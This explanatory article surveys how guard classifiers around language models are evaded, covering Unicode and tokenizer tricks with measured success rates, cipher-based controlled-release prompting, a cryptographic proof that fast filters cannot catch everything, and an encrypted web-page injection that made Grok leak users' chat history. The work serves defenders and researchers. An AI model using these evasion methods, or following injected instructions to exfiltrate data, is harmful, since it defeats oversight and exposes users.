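# Attacks on the Guard Models, Purifiers and Extractors That Protect Language Models

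## What models stand in front of a language model, and what must an attacker get past?

A company that offers a language model through a website or a programming interface (API) usually places smaller models around it. Some screen or rewrite what users send, and others check what the model writes back. The model that answers the user is the target model, and it forms a pipeline with the auxiliary models around it. Developers build pipelines because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not been enough. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a system give a harmful answer it should have refused. Security engineers call the layered approach defense in depth. Every layer misses some attacks, but the builders hope that no single request gets past all of them. By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were protecting Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 this way, as McKenzie, Hollinsworth and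 colleagues note in *STACK* (2025).

### One request, from prompt to answer

Some pipelines first pass a prompt through a purifier, a model or procedure that rewrites or perturbs the text to remove adversarial content. One kind of purifier paraphrases the prompt, on the theory that a carefully tuned string of characters stops working once the wording changes. Another makes several randomly altered copies and pools the results. An extractor is a trained network that keeps some of the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) and masks the rest. Purifiers and extractors do not have to judge whether a request is harmful, but they change the text the target model reads, so they can damage a harmless prompt.

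Many pipelines have no purifier or extractor and begin with a guard, an auxiliary model that labels text as allowed or harmful and blocks what it labels harmful. An input classifier is a guard that reads only the prompt, before the target model responds. A harmful label can also lead to routing the request elsewhere, logging it or escalating it for further review, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open guard of this type.

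An input classifier cannot detect harm that first appears in the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer drifts, several paragraphs in, into explaining how to make the poison. A conversation can also escalate so slowly that no single message looks bad. The target model often reads text that the user never wrote, such as web pages, documents and the results of software tools. Any of these may carry a prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions that make the model act against its user or operator.

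The prompt then reaches the target model, which may itself refuse. If it answers, an output classifier checks the response. Some output classifiers need the full text, so the service must either hold the answer back until the check finishes or let the user read it unchecked. Streaming guards avoid this by scoring the response as it appears and cutting it off if necessary. HaloGuard 2.0 computes a probability of harm after every token and stops the answer when one token scores at least 0.975, or when two tokens in a row both score at least 0.70. The higher threshold catches harmful answers that are too short to produce a run of high-scoring tokens. The lower one catches gradual drift, and requiring two tokens in a row keeps it from reacting to an isolated spike. Streaming is hard because the opening of an answer is often ambiguous. A sentence that begins to explain how to make a compound could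 still lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure.

HaloGuard 2.0 scores only the response but reads the prompt as context, so it is strictly a transcript classifier, a guard that reads prompt and response together. Reading both helps because a harmful answer can look innocent alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, describes attackers instructing models to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", for example. The team replaced its input classifier with a transcript classifier for this reason. McKenzie and colleagues preferred an output classifier, which reads only what the target model wrote. They point out that a transcript classifier also reads the attacker's own words, so a trick that gets past the input classifier may get past it too. Both points are sound. Reading the prompt makes a guard harder to fool with coded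 language, but it also lets the attacker target the guard directly.

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the target model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes each token, rather than text. In the simplest version, which Cunningham and colleagues take as their starting point, the probability of harm at token $t$ is $\sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$. Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. Their refined version averages the sums over a sliding window of tokens during training, so that one odd token cannot get a whole exchange flagged as harmful. The target model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *PGuard* (2026) calls guards that use the protected model's own signals native, and separate models external. Only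 someone with access to the target model's internals can attach a probe, so a business that rents the model through an ordinary API has to use guards that read text.

### The pipeline as a formula

McKenzie and colleagues treat the pipeline as a wrapper around the target model. Write $m(q)$ for the target model's response to a query $q$. The input classifier $f_q$ and the output classifier $f_r$ each return a score between 0 and 1, and each has a threshold, $t_q$ and $t_r$. The user of the pipeline then receives

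$$
p(m)(q) = \begin{cases} m(q) & \text{if } f_q(q) < t_q \text{ and } f_r(m(q)) < t_r \\ \text{an empty string} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

So the attacker's text $q$ must score below $t_q$ and get the target model to give a harmful answer $m(q)$ that scores below $t_r$. The attacker writes only $q$, and so can reach the output classifier only through the target model. A transcript classifier adds a condition on a score $f_t(q, m(q))$. A purifier or extractor $g$ instead changes the input, so the target model receives $g(q)$ and the attack must still work after that change.

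To succeed, an attack must pass every check and still obtain a useful answer. Disguising a question can alter it so much that the answer is useless, so McKenzie and colleagues always judge the response against the original query. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. McKenzie and colleagues count a response only if a language model acting as judge finds no refusal and gives full marks for both specificity and convincingness. Other studies use looser criteria, and some count only evasion of the guard, which overstates the danger whenever the target model would have refused anyway. ASR also depends on the number of tries. McKenzie and colleagues gave one of their attacks 40 attempts at each request and another 1,000, and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked.

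### Where to set the threshold

Some guards output a score directly, while others output a word and the score is taken from the underlying probabilities. Llama Guard 3, for example, outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of the first token serves as the score, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page. Someone has to choose the cut-off score for both kinds of guard.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its guard behaves as follows (the numbers are invented).

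| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, of 9,900 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 990 | 10% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 blocks ten more harmful requests and 891 more harmless ones. At 0.2, over nine in ten blocked requests are harmless, because harmful requests are rare in this traffic. This is why companies care so much about the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a guard or pipeline blocks. Adding guards can raise this rate. If two guards each block 1% of harmless requests, the pipeline blocks between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

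Researchers and companies accept very different refusal rates. McKenzie and colleagues let their pipelines refuse 15% of harmless queries. They call this rate impractically high but chose it to favor the defender. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They consider even the 0.38% refusal rate of an earlier Anthropic system an obstacle to deployment. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

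Real guards show the same trade-off. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen Team, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and its loose mode lets it through. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores for both modes, on a scale of 0 to 100. A guard's F1 score falls when it misses harmful text or raises false alarms. On prompts from the Aegis benchmark, the largest version scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, loose mode does better, with 82.8 against 68.9 for strict mode. The report's average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode for each benchmark. A deployer can't choose that way with unknown traffic, and either mode used throughout averages about 86. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes a related weakness. Qwen3Guard had the best average score for ranking harmful text above harmless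 text, but at its actual cut-off it trailed a rival on two sets of prompts.

Retraining a guard can move it along the same scale. Lin, You and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect-Guard*, taught Llama Guard 3 to write a short analysis before its verdict. On the WildGuardTest test set, it then caught 86.3% of harmful prompts, up from 66.3%, but its false positives rose from 34 to 142 out of 945 harmless prompts (about 4% to 15%). Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that Llama Guard models were at the permissive extreme, passing 97–99% of harmless prompts but catching only 4.5–21.8% of harmful ones.

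### Why guards are small, and which ones people use

A guard screens harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so the computation it needs grows with the service's total traffic. An input classifier can also delay the first word of the answer, and an output classifier that waits for the full text can delay the whole answer. McKenzie and colleagues therefore required every guard in their pipelines to be smaller than the target model, and they expect most practical deployments to do the same.

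When Cunningham and colleagues moved to a transcript classifier built on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's small models, it cost about 50% more to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced. To reduce the cost, the team put a cheaper classifier in front, about a third of the size and cost of the main one, and passed on only the exchanges it flagged, roughly 10% of traffic. A false alarm at this first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the cheaper classifier can flag exchanges more readily. It still accounts for about 77% of the system's cost because it has to read every exchange.

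Open guards have been shrinking too. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports accuracy competitive with guards 23 to 90 times its size, at 16 times the throughput. HaloGuard 2.0 has 0.8 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) and adds 0.37 milliseconds per token to each response when one high-end chip monitors 64 responses at once. IBM recommends its main guards for jobs such as monitoring and spot checks. For users with tighter limits, it suggests a 38-million-parameter model that recognizes hate, abuse and profanity. An operator who ignores these limits may end up checking only a fraction of the content, as Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak warn in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (2026).

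Open-weight guards are natural subjects for outside researchers because anyone can download them. Five families recur in the studies. These are their current versions as of late 2026, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Family | Developer | Current version | Size | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama Guard 4 | 12B | Labels prompts and responses, text and images, and names the type of harm |
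| ShieldGemma | Google | ShieldGemma 1 for text, ShieldGemma 2 for images | 2B, 9B and 27B for text; 4B for images | Checks content against set safety policies |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | The original 2024 release | 7B | Labels prompts and responses, and detects refusals |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 4.1 | 8B | Judges prompts and responses against built-in or custom criteria |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | The 2025 release | 0.6B, 4B and 8B | Three labels, with whole-text and streaming variants |

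The details for Llama Guard come from NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page, and those for ShieldGemma from Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page. ShieldGemma 2 handles only images, so it did not replace the first version. According to IBM, Granite Guardian 4.1 replaced version 3.3. Newer guards include HaloGuard 2.0 and the 3B model in Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, but the older five remain the usual baselines. Lenin and colleagues still compared their work with Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard in November 2026.

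### What the attacker can observe

How hard a pipeline is to break depends partly on what it gives away. McKenzie and colleagues place attackers on two axes.

Attacks differ partly in how much the attacker learns about each component. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute exact scores and gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the score. With black-box access, the attacker gets one bit from a guard, flagged or not flagged, and only the text of the answer from the target model. Some services fall in between and return token probabilities along with the text. An attacker who gets only one bit from the guard can still obtain a graded signal by adding the same string to 16 different harmful requests and counting how many get through.

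The other axis is whether the attacker can tell the components apart. At one end, the attacker can query each component separately. This matters because a company may sell its moderation classifier as a separate service or build a guard on open weights. The attacker can then practice on a proxy model, a stand-in that they control, and use what works against the real system. Separate access to every component would make no sense as a threat, because an attacker who can query the target model directly has no need to beat its guards.

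In the middle of this axis, the attacker can only query the whole pipeline but can work out which component blocked each query. McKenzie and colleagues consider this the realistic case. In their 2025 tests, the Claude Opus 4 API disclosed which component had blocked a query, and for GPT-5 an attacker could infer it over successive queries. A guard often returns the same refusal every time, while a target model varies its wording, and a quick refusal suggests that an early component blocked the query. Knowing this, the attacker can work on one barrier at a time. At the far end, the pipeline reveals only that a request failed, so the attacker cannot tell which part of the prompt to fix. Developers might aim for this, but McKenzie and colleagues doubt that many will achieve it, because timing and similar side channels have so often leaked information from systems thought to be secure, including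 implementations of RSA encryption.

Four general attacks turn up again and again in the experiments:

- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) appends a string of tokens to the prompt and uses the model's gradients to search for the tokens that make a harmful answer most likely.
- PAIR (prompt automatic iterative refinement) has a second language model rewrite the prompt over and over in light of the target model's replies.
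- PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts) paraphrases the request using persuasion techniques from social science, such as an appeal to logic or to expert authority.
- Best-of-N tries random variations of the prompt, with shuffled letters or odd capitals for instance, until one of them works.

GCG needs white-box access to a model, though not necessarily the one under attack, because the strings it finds sometimes work on other models. The other three attacks need only a way to send prompts and read replies. All four were designed to attack a language model rather than the guards around it, so an attacker who uses one against a guarded pipeline is relying on the same prompt to get past the guards as well.

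## Why do guards miss requests that the model behind them understands?

A disguise that gets a harmful request past a guard helps the attacker only if the target model can still understand the request. It usually can, because it is larger than the guard and was trained on far more varied text. It can also use thousands of tokens to work out what a prompt means, while most guards have to classify the prompt in a fraction of a second. Attackers exploit each of these differences.

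### Altered characters and split tokens

Before either model receives a request, a tokenizer converts the text into numbered tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a small change in spelling can change the input a great deal. If someone replaces a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, or inserts an invisible character in the middle of a word, the word looks the same to a human reader, but the tokenizer breaks it into rare fragments. A small guard's training data may have included few such fragments, while the target model has often been trained on enough misspelled and badly encoded text to recover the meaning.

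Llama 3's tokenizer always splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" spell the same word. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) gave three models harmful requests split in non-standard ways. The models still understood the requests, and the splits bypassed their safety training about as well as leading attacks do, without changing any letters.

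Guards handle altered text less well than the models they protect. In *Emoji Attack* (2024), splitting the words of harmful answers, even with a plain space, misled Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldLM. In *The TokenBreak Attack*, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) got text past classifiers by adding letters to certain words. This worked on classifiers with two common types of tokenizer, byte pair encoding and WordPiece, but not on those with a third type, Unigram. Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer type, so an attacker who knows a guard's family can predict whether it is vulnerable. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers advised choosing Unigram models where possible and training guards on examples of the trick.

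The broadest measurements come from Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*. They altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks, using twelve ways of changing characters and eight ways of changing words. They sent the results to six guards: Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, Meta's Prompt Guard (a small detector, separate from Llama Guard), two versions of a detector from Protect AI, and one detector each from NVIDIA and Vijil. The attack success rates (ASR) given here are averages across the guards and count only evasion of the guard.

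| Alteration | ASR, prompt injections | ASR, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the text inside an emoji's invisible data | 100% | 100% |
| Hiding the text in invisible Unicode tags | 90% | 82% |
| Replacing letters with digits | 81% | 95% |
| Reversing the direction of the text | 79% | 99% |
| Turning letters upside down | 64% | 100% |
| Swapping influential words for near-synonyms (TextFooler) | 46% | 48% |
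| Deleting random characters | 27% | 8% |

Accents, look-alike letters, zero-width characters, underlining and full-width letters all fell between 44% and 76%.

These rates include prompts that the guards already passed before any alteration, which matters a lot for some of them. Azure Prompt Shield missed about 41% of unaltered injections and 72% of altered ones. Protect AI's first version went from 62% to 77%. The detectors that began near perfect lost far more: Meta's Prompt Guard went from under 1% to 70%, and Vijil's from about 1% to 88%. (The comparison is approximate, since the unaltered figures appear to come from a slightly larger set of 650 prompts.)

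An altered prompt must also still work on the target model after it evades the guard. Hackett and colleagues checked this by placing the guards in front of GPT-4o-mini, but they acknowledge that it needs more rigorous measurement. That need is greatest for the 100% in the first row, because when the text is invisible, the guard has nothing to read and the target model may have nothing to read either. In *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), which tested whether language models obey invisible instructions, the highest compliance rates, from 69% to 100%, required a prompt that also explained how to decode the hidden text. A guard could look for this explanation because it is visible. The danger grew when models could run code, because they could then decode characters that they would otherwise have ignored.

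The guards were weak against very different attacks, so an attacker who fails with one method has good reason to try another. Altering characters got injections past Protect AI's second version only 20% of the time, but changing words worked 68% of the time. Meta's Prompt Guard showed the reverse, with success rates of 70% for character changes and 3% for word changes.

Word attacks rank the words in a prompt by their influence on the guard's score and then change the most influential ones. Azure Prompt Shield returns only a label, so Hackett and colleagues took the rankings from the second version of Protect AI's guard, whose scores they could see. With injections, these rankings improved seven of the eight word attacks on Azure, raising the success rate of one from 61% to 72%. With jailbreaks, they changed the results by at most three prompts out of 78, too few to conclude much.

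### Undoing the alterations

Defenders can normalize text before the guard reads it by removing invisible characters and turning look-alikes back into ordinary letters. Research on a related problem, detecting AI-written text, suggests that this works well when the list of replacements is short. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), zero-width characters made one detector flag 98.5% of human texts as AI-written, and cleaning the text brought the rate back to 1.0%. A table of 47 look-alike pairs restored most of the detection lost to substituted letters. The Unicode standard's full list of look-alikes removed more of the substituted characters (98.0% against 61.8%) but did not restore detection. It also changed 15% of clean documents, against 3% for the short table, and raised false positives for four of nine detectors.

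*Baszta* (2026) reports similar gains for a Polish safety classifier. Six kinds of alteration lowered the classifier's average F1 score by 9 points, and normalizing the text recovered 6.9 of them. After normalization, look-alike letters no longer changed any of its classifications. The test favored the classifier, though, because the developers had generated the alterations that normalization undid. They warn that the test does not establish how the classifier would perform against an adaptive attacker.

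Removing every unusual character would damage legitimate text. Zero-width characters join letters in several Indian scripts and hold some emoji together, as *Reverse CAPTCHA* points out, so a filter must target the specific patterns attackers use. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends checking both the raw and the normalized text and raising an alert when they differ in suspicious ways. It also recommends testing that the guard's tokenizer and the target model's tokenizer treat unusual characters the same way.

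Normalization stops helping once the attacker moves from odd characters to encodings. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that make payments, reports that its input scanner detected look-alike, zero-width and full-width characters but missed instructions written in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, or in the encoding that web addresses use. Developers can add a decoder for each, but attackers can nest encodings, and the scanner would then have to decode and rescan until the text stopped changing.

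### Requests unlike the training data

A guard can also read every word correctly and still miss a harmful request because it doesn't resemble the requests the guard was trained on. Young tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new, many of them harmful requests presented as research or business. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B had the smallest drop in accuracy, from 56.2% on the public prompts to 49.7% on the new ones.

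Accuracy exaggerates the drop for some guards because about 38% of the prompts in the public set are harmless, compared with 7% in the new one. A guard that let every prompt through would score 38% and then 7% without getting worse at recognizing harm. Young's totals are enough to roughly calculate accuracy on harmful prompts alone. The ranges in the last two columns reflect uncertainty about the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

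| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts labeled correctly, public | Harmful prompts labeled correctly, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

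Llama Guard 3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B hardly changed either, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts in each set, mislabeled a third of the harmless ones, and sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. The three strongest guards did get worse at catching harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard went from catching nine in ten to about one in three.

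Young suggests that the strongest guards may have trained on the public prompts, a problem known as benchmark contamination. This is plausible because the prompts were available to anyone assembling training data, but Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove it. The new prompts also differed in style. Requests in the public benchmark, JailbreakBench, mostly state their harmful purpose outright, and the ten guards together got between 9% and 28% of them wrong, depending on the category. On 28 new requests framed as ordinary corporate business, their error rate was 96.8%. A guard that had learned mainly from blunt requests would show much the same pattern even if it had never encountered JailbreakBench.

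Some of the new prompts are also ambiguous. In one, the writer claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the company's vendor database. Young counts it as social engineering, but a new supplier could send the same message. Young wrote the prompts partly to test styles expected to succeed. There are only 145 of them, so the margin of error is about 8 points.

On this evidence, harder prompts explain the fall at least as well as contamination. A test could separate the two explanations by using newly written prompts that are as blunt as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard still caught nine in ten, memorization could not be the main cause. Contamination would make the published scores unreliable for choosing a guard, while trouble recognizing harmful requests framed as professional ones would call for different training data.

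Using a larger guard did not help in Young's tests. ShieldGemma's 9B version caught 32% of harmful prompts, while its 2B version caught 45%. Llama Guard 3's 8B version caught 22% and its 1B version 58%, but part of that difference is because the 1B version is stricter. It also wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts, against 3% for the 8B version.

Attack prompts can be unfamiliar to a guard even when nobody designed them to evade it. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that generate several candidate answers and use a scoring model to choose one. Its method, RefDiv, evolves prompts over many rounds, first favoring those that push the candidates toward compliance and later those that make the candidates as alike as possible. If all the candidates are harmful, the scoring model has no safe answer to choose. The search did not use a guard, but prompts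 made against Llama 3.1-8B, in a system that generated eight candidates, passed four guards (Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and two OpenAI moderation services) about 82% of the time on average. This figure measures only evasion of the guards.

Prompts made against Llama 3.1-8B transferred best. Nahin and colleagues suggest that the search can break weaker models, such as Mistral-7B, without finding strong prompts. They also tried filtering by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. This can catch the gibberish that some automated attacks produce. They discarded the most improbable 10% of all attack prompts, and then 20%. RefDiv still succeeded 42.7% of the time, because most of its prompts are fluent.

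### A proof that no fast filter can catch everything

Better training data could narrow that weakness, and normalization could remove much of the confusion over characters. The difference in computing power is harder to remove, because a guard is only useful if it takes less computing power to run than the target model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that this difference rules out a perfect prompt filter.

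The theorem applies to any simple language model $G$ that writes a wide variety of harmless prompts. For each such $G$, there is an adversarial prompt writer $G'$ that is about as fast as $G$, and a target model $M'$ that obeys harmful requests hidden in the prompts of $G'$. No filter that runs significantly faster than $M'$ can distinguish the adversarial prompts from the harmless ones.

The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996. The maker picks two secret primes $p$ and $q$, publishes their product $n = pq$ and a number $r$, and asks for

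$$
f(n, r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n .
$$

A solver who does not know the primes has to square $r$, take the remainder after division by $n$, and repeat this $t$ times. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers do not help. The maker, who knows the primes, can take a shortcut by reducing the exponent to $e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$ and computing $r^e \bmod n$.

For example, take $p = 5$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, so that $n = 55$. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The maker divides $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by $(5-1)(11-1) = 40$, keeps the remainder 24, and computes $2^{24} \bmod 55 = 16$. The shortcut saves almost nothing with numbers this small, but when the primes are hundreds of digits long and $t$ is in the billions, the maker finishes at once while the solver must do billions of squarings.

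The assumption is that such puzzles exist, meaning that nobody without the secret can solve them much faster than intended. Quantum computers could break this version, but cryptographers have recently built others from lattice problems, which may resist them. The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker takes a harmful request $m$, makes a puzzle $x$ with solution $g(x)$, and encrypts $m$ with the solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together form a string $R = (x, \mathrm{Enc}(g(x), m))$. Without the solution, $R$ looks like random bits.
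2. The attacker runs $G$ to write a prompt. A language model picks each token partly at random, and the attacker uses the bits of $R$ in place of random numbers. The result is fluent, harmless-looking text.
3. The filter examines the text. Even if it works backward and recovers $R$, it finds bits that look random, just as it would for a harmless prompt. To learn more it would have to solve the puzzle, and it does not have the time.
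4. The target model $M'$ recovers $R$, spends the $t$ steps on the puzzle, decrypts $m$ and follows it.

Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters more powerful than the target model. Even these fail if the attacker and the target model share a secret key, or if the target model has a public key that the attacker can use. A filter that edits prompts instead of rejecting them, as a purifier does, also fails if a suitable watermark (a hidden statistical signal in text) survives the edits it can make.

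Output filters can also fail, even when they run for longer than the target model. This result requires harm that the filter cannot recognize without solving a puzzle. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize, as in a plainly written recipe for a bomb. Their example of harm that is hard to recognize is a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain clients.

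The theorem proves only that there exists a model that such a filter cannot protect. The model in the proof contains a routine that solves puzzles and obeys the instructions inside them. No ordinary developer would build that deliberately, and the theorem does not show that any existing model behaves this way. It also does not predict how often real attacks will succeed, because it concerns filters that must work in every case. It assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot use the model's internals, so it does not cover guards with more computing time or access to the activations.

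Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million through Ethereum contracts, which exploited a flaw that had once looked theoretical. They conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because an imperfect filter may still stop most attackers. But the proof is a good reason to doubt any vendor who promises that a small, fast guard will catch everything.

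### Disguises that take work to undo

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, looked for the same weakness in ordinary commercial models. Their attack disguises a known jailbreak so that recovering it is simple but slow. To a fast guard, the prompt looks like a decoding exercise. The target model decodes the hidden text and writes it out, and the attacker then refers back to it. The jailbreak is now in the conversation as the model's own output, which input classifiers typically do not check. One version requires many decoding steps, and the other makes the prompt longer than a small guard can read.

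The team tested the first version by hand on four chat products in 2025, using twelve harmful requests on each. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), and some cells include partial successes.

| Model | Plain request | Known jailbreak alone | Controlled-release prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| Grok 3 | 17% | 92% | 100% |
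| Mistral's Magistral | 50% | 92% | 92% |

The disguise clearly mattered for Gemini and DeepSeek. It added little or nothing for Grok and Magistral, because the jailbreak already worked without it. The team could not inspect the products' guards and inferred their presence from how the products rejected plainer prompts. Further tests on Gemini fit that explanation. The slow-decoding version became more likely to succeed than to fail once the prompt exceeded about 800 tokens, and the long version reached that point at around 10,000. For comparison, Meta's small Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens.

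The attack is less closely tied to the theorem than the paper's framing suggests. It disguises requests with simple ciphers, with no proof that they take long to undo, and Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge that it has no formal connection to the cryptographic construction. Someone could build a fast decoder for any particular cipher, but the researchers argue that attackers can always switch to another.

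To see whether a larger guard would help, the team also tested 14 open guards, counting a model's fast and reasoning modes separately, and gave each one 4,000 disguised prompts of each type. YuFeng-XGuard, an Alibaba guard with an optional reasoning mode, missed the attacks in both modes, although reasoning made it 9 to 54 times slower. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, detected all of them. It took about 3.5 seconds per prompt on average, roughly 70 times as long as a fast classifier, and needed tens of thousands of tokens for the disguised prompts. Few companies would accept that much delay and computation for every incoming message.

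PIGuard, a small guard with 184 million parameters, complicates the argument. It gave the slow-decoding prompts an average score of 0.96, well above its threshold of about 0.50, although it missed the long version, which averaged 0.26. PIGuard runs in 6 milliseconds and could not have decoded the prompts in that time, so it must have responded to their appearance, which means that a guard can flag a disguised message without decoding it.

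*Broken-Token* (2025) detects disguised requests by measuring the average number of characters per token. Tokenizers break enciphered text into shorter tokens than ordinary language, so an unusually low average suggests a disguise. The check takes almost no compute, but a disguise written in ordinary words would presumably pass it. It would also flag some messages from students learning about ciphers and programmers debugging encoded data. It therefore seems better suited to triggering a closer look than to refusing requests, much as Anthropic's lightweight first-stage classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. Fairoze and colleagues doubt that such cascades can work, because the first stage is too weak to recognize these prompts. PIGuard's result suggests that a first stage can sometimes recognize them, though attackers could look for disguises that appear more ordinary.

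Checking the output avoids much of the problem. The attacker wants an answer in plain language, which an output classifier can check no matter how the attacker disguised the question. The classifier may even catch the attack before the answer begins, since the target model writes out the hidden jailbreak when decoding it. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted the attack. Fairoze and colleagues often saw them begin a harmful answer and then withdraw it, which suggests that these products were checking outputs.

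That check has to cover everything the user can see. DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok displayed the model's reasoning, and all three sometimes revealed harmful details there while refusing in the final answer, even when the request was not disguised. An attacker can also ask for the answer in code. This worked on Gemini for 67% of the requests, though the answers were badly distorted, and it never worked on the other three.

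### Encrypted instructions

In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI published an attack on the chatbot Grok that used real encryption and aimed to steal data. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes encrypted instructions that the model decrypts in its own sandbox, the closed environment where it runs code. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), the attacker puts the encrypted instructions and a key on a web page. When a user asks for a summary of the page, the chatbot decrypts the instructions and follows them. This is a prompt injection, so the user does nothing wrong and may never notice. SC Media adds that the method has also bypassed safety rules in Google's Gemini.

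The AI Downside's *Grok Can Leak Your Chat History to a Web Page* (2026) relays more of Adversa's account. The stolen data included the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and current chat history. The attack worked in about 40% of roughly 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%, but even 20% would be serious for an attack that needs only a request for a summary. Adversa reported the problem on June 3 and could still reproduce it on August 19. Adversa sells security products for AI agents, so it has an interest in publicizing such flaws.

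A bigger guard would not have solved this, because no classifier can break modern encryption by reading the encrypted text. The target model could decrypt the text because it had the key and a tool that could use it, while guards typically scan the page as static text without running any code. Developers could give the guard a sandbox too, though its checks would take longer. An ordinary guard could also check the output of the target model's tools, where the decrypted instructions appear as plain text, before the target model acts on them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* describes a similar attack and suggests also watching for code that decodes invisible characters.

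An activation probe reads the target model's internal activations, so it works from the same tokens as the target. If the target decodes a disguised request, the probe can monitor the activations as that happens, without decoding the request itself. The theorem of Ball and colleagues does not cover filters with access to the target's activations, but a probe may still fail. Developers still train probes on labeled examples, so a harmful request framed as routine business could get past a probe, just as it got past the guards in Young's tests.

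## Why do guards that pass fixed tests fail against attackers who adapt?

Most of the tests described so far, including Young's, used static attacks, which are prepared in advance. Real attackers can keep revising their attacks after a company deploys its guard. They can send the guard prompts, discard the ones it blocks and build on the ones that come close. An attack developed this way against a particular defense is called adaptive.

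Suppose a test has $n$ harmful requests, and let $s(a, i)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $i$ and 0 if it fails. A static test uses one prepared attack $a_i$ for each request. In an adaptive test, the attacker tries a whole set of attacks $A_i$ and needs only one to work:

$$
\text{ASR}_{\text{static}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a_i, i) \qquad\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{adaptive}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a \in A_i} s(a, i)
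$$

If $A_i$ includes the prepared attack, the adaptive rate cannot be lower than the static one, and it can be far higher. Finding the true worst-case rate would require trying every possible text, which is impossible, so an adaptive test also gives only a minimum for that rate. A low adaptive rate may mean that the guard is strong or that the search was weak.

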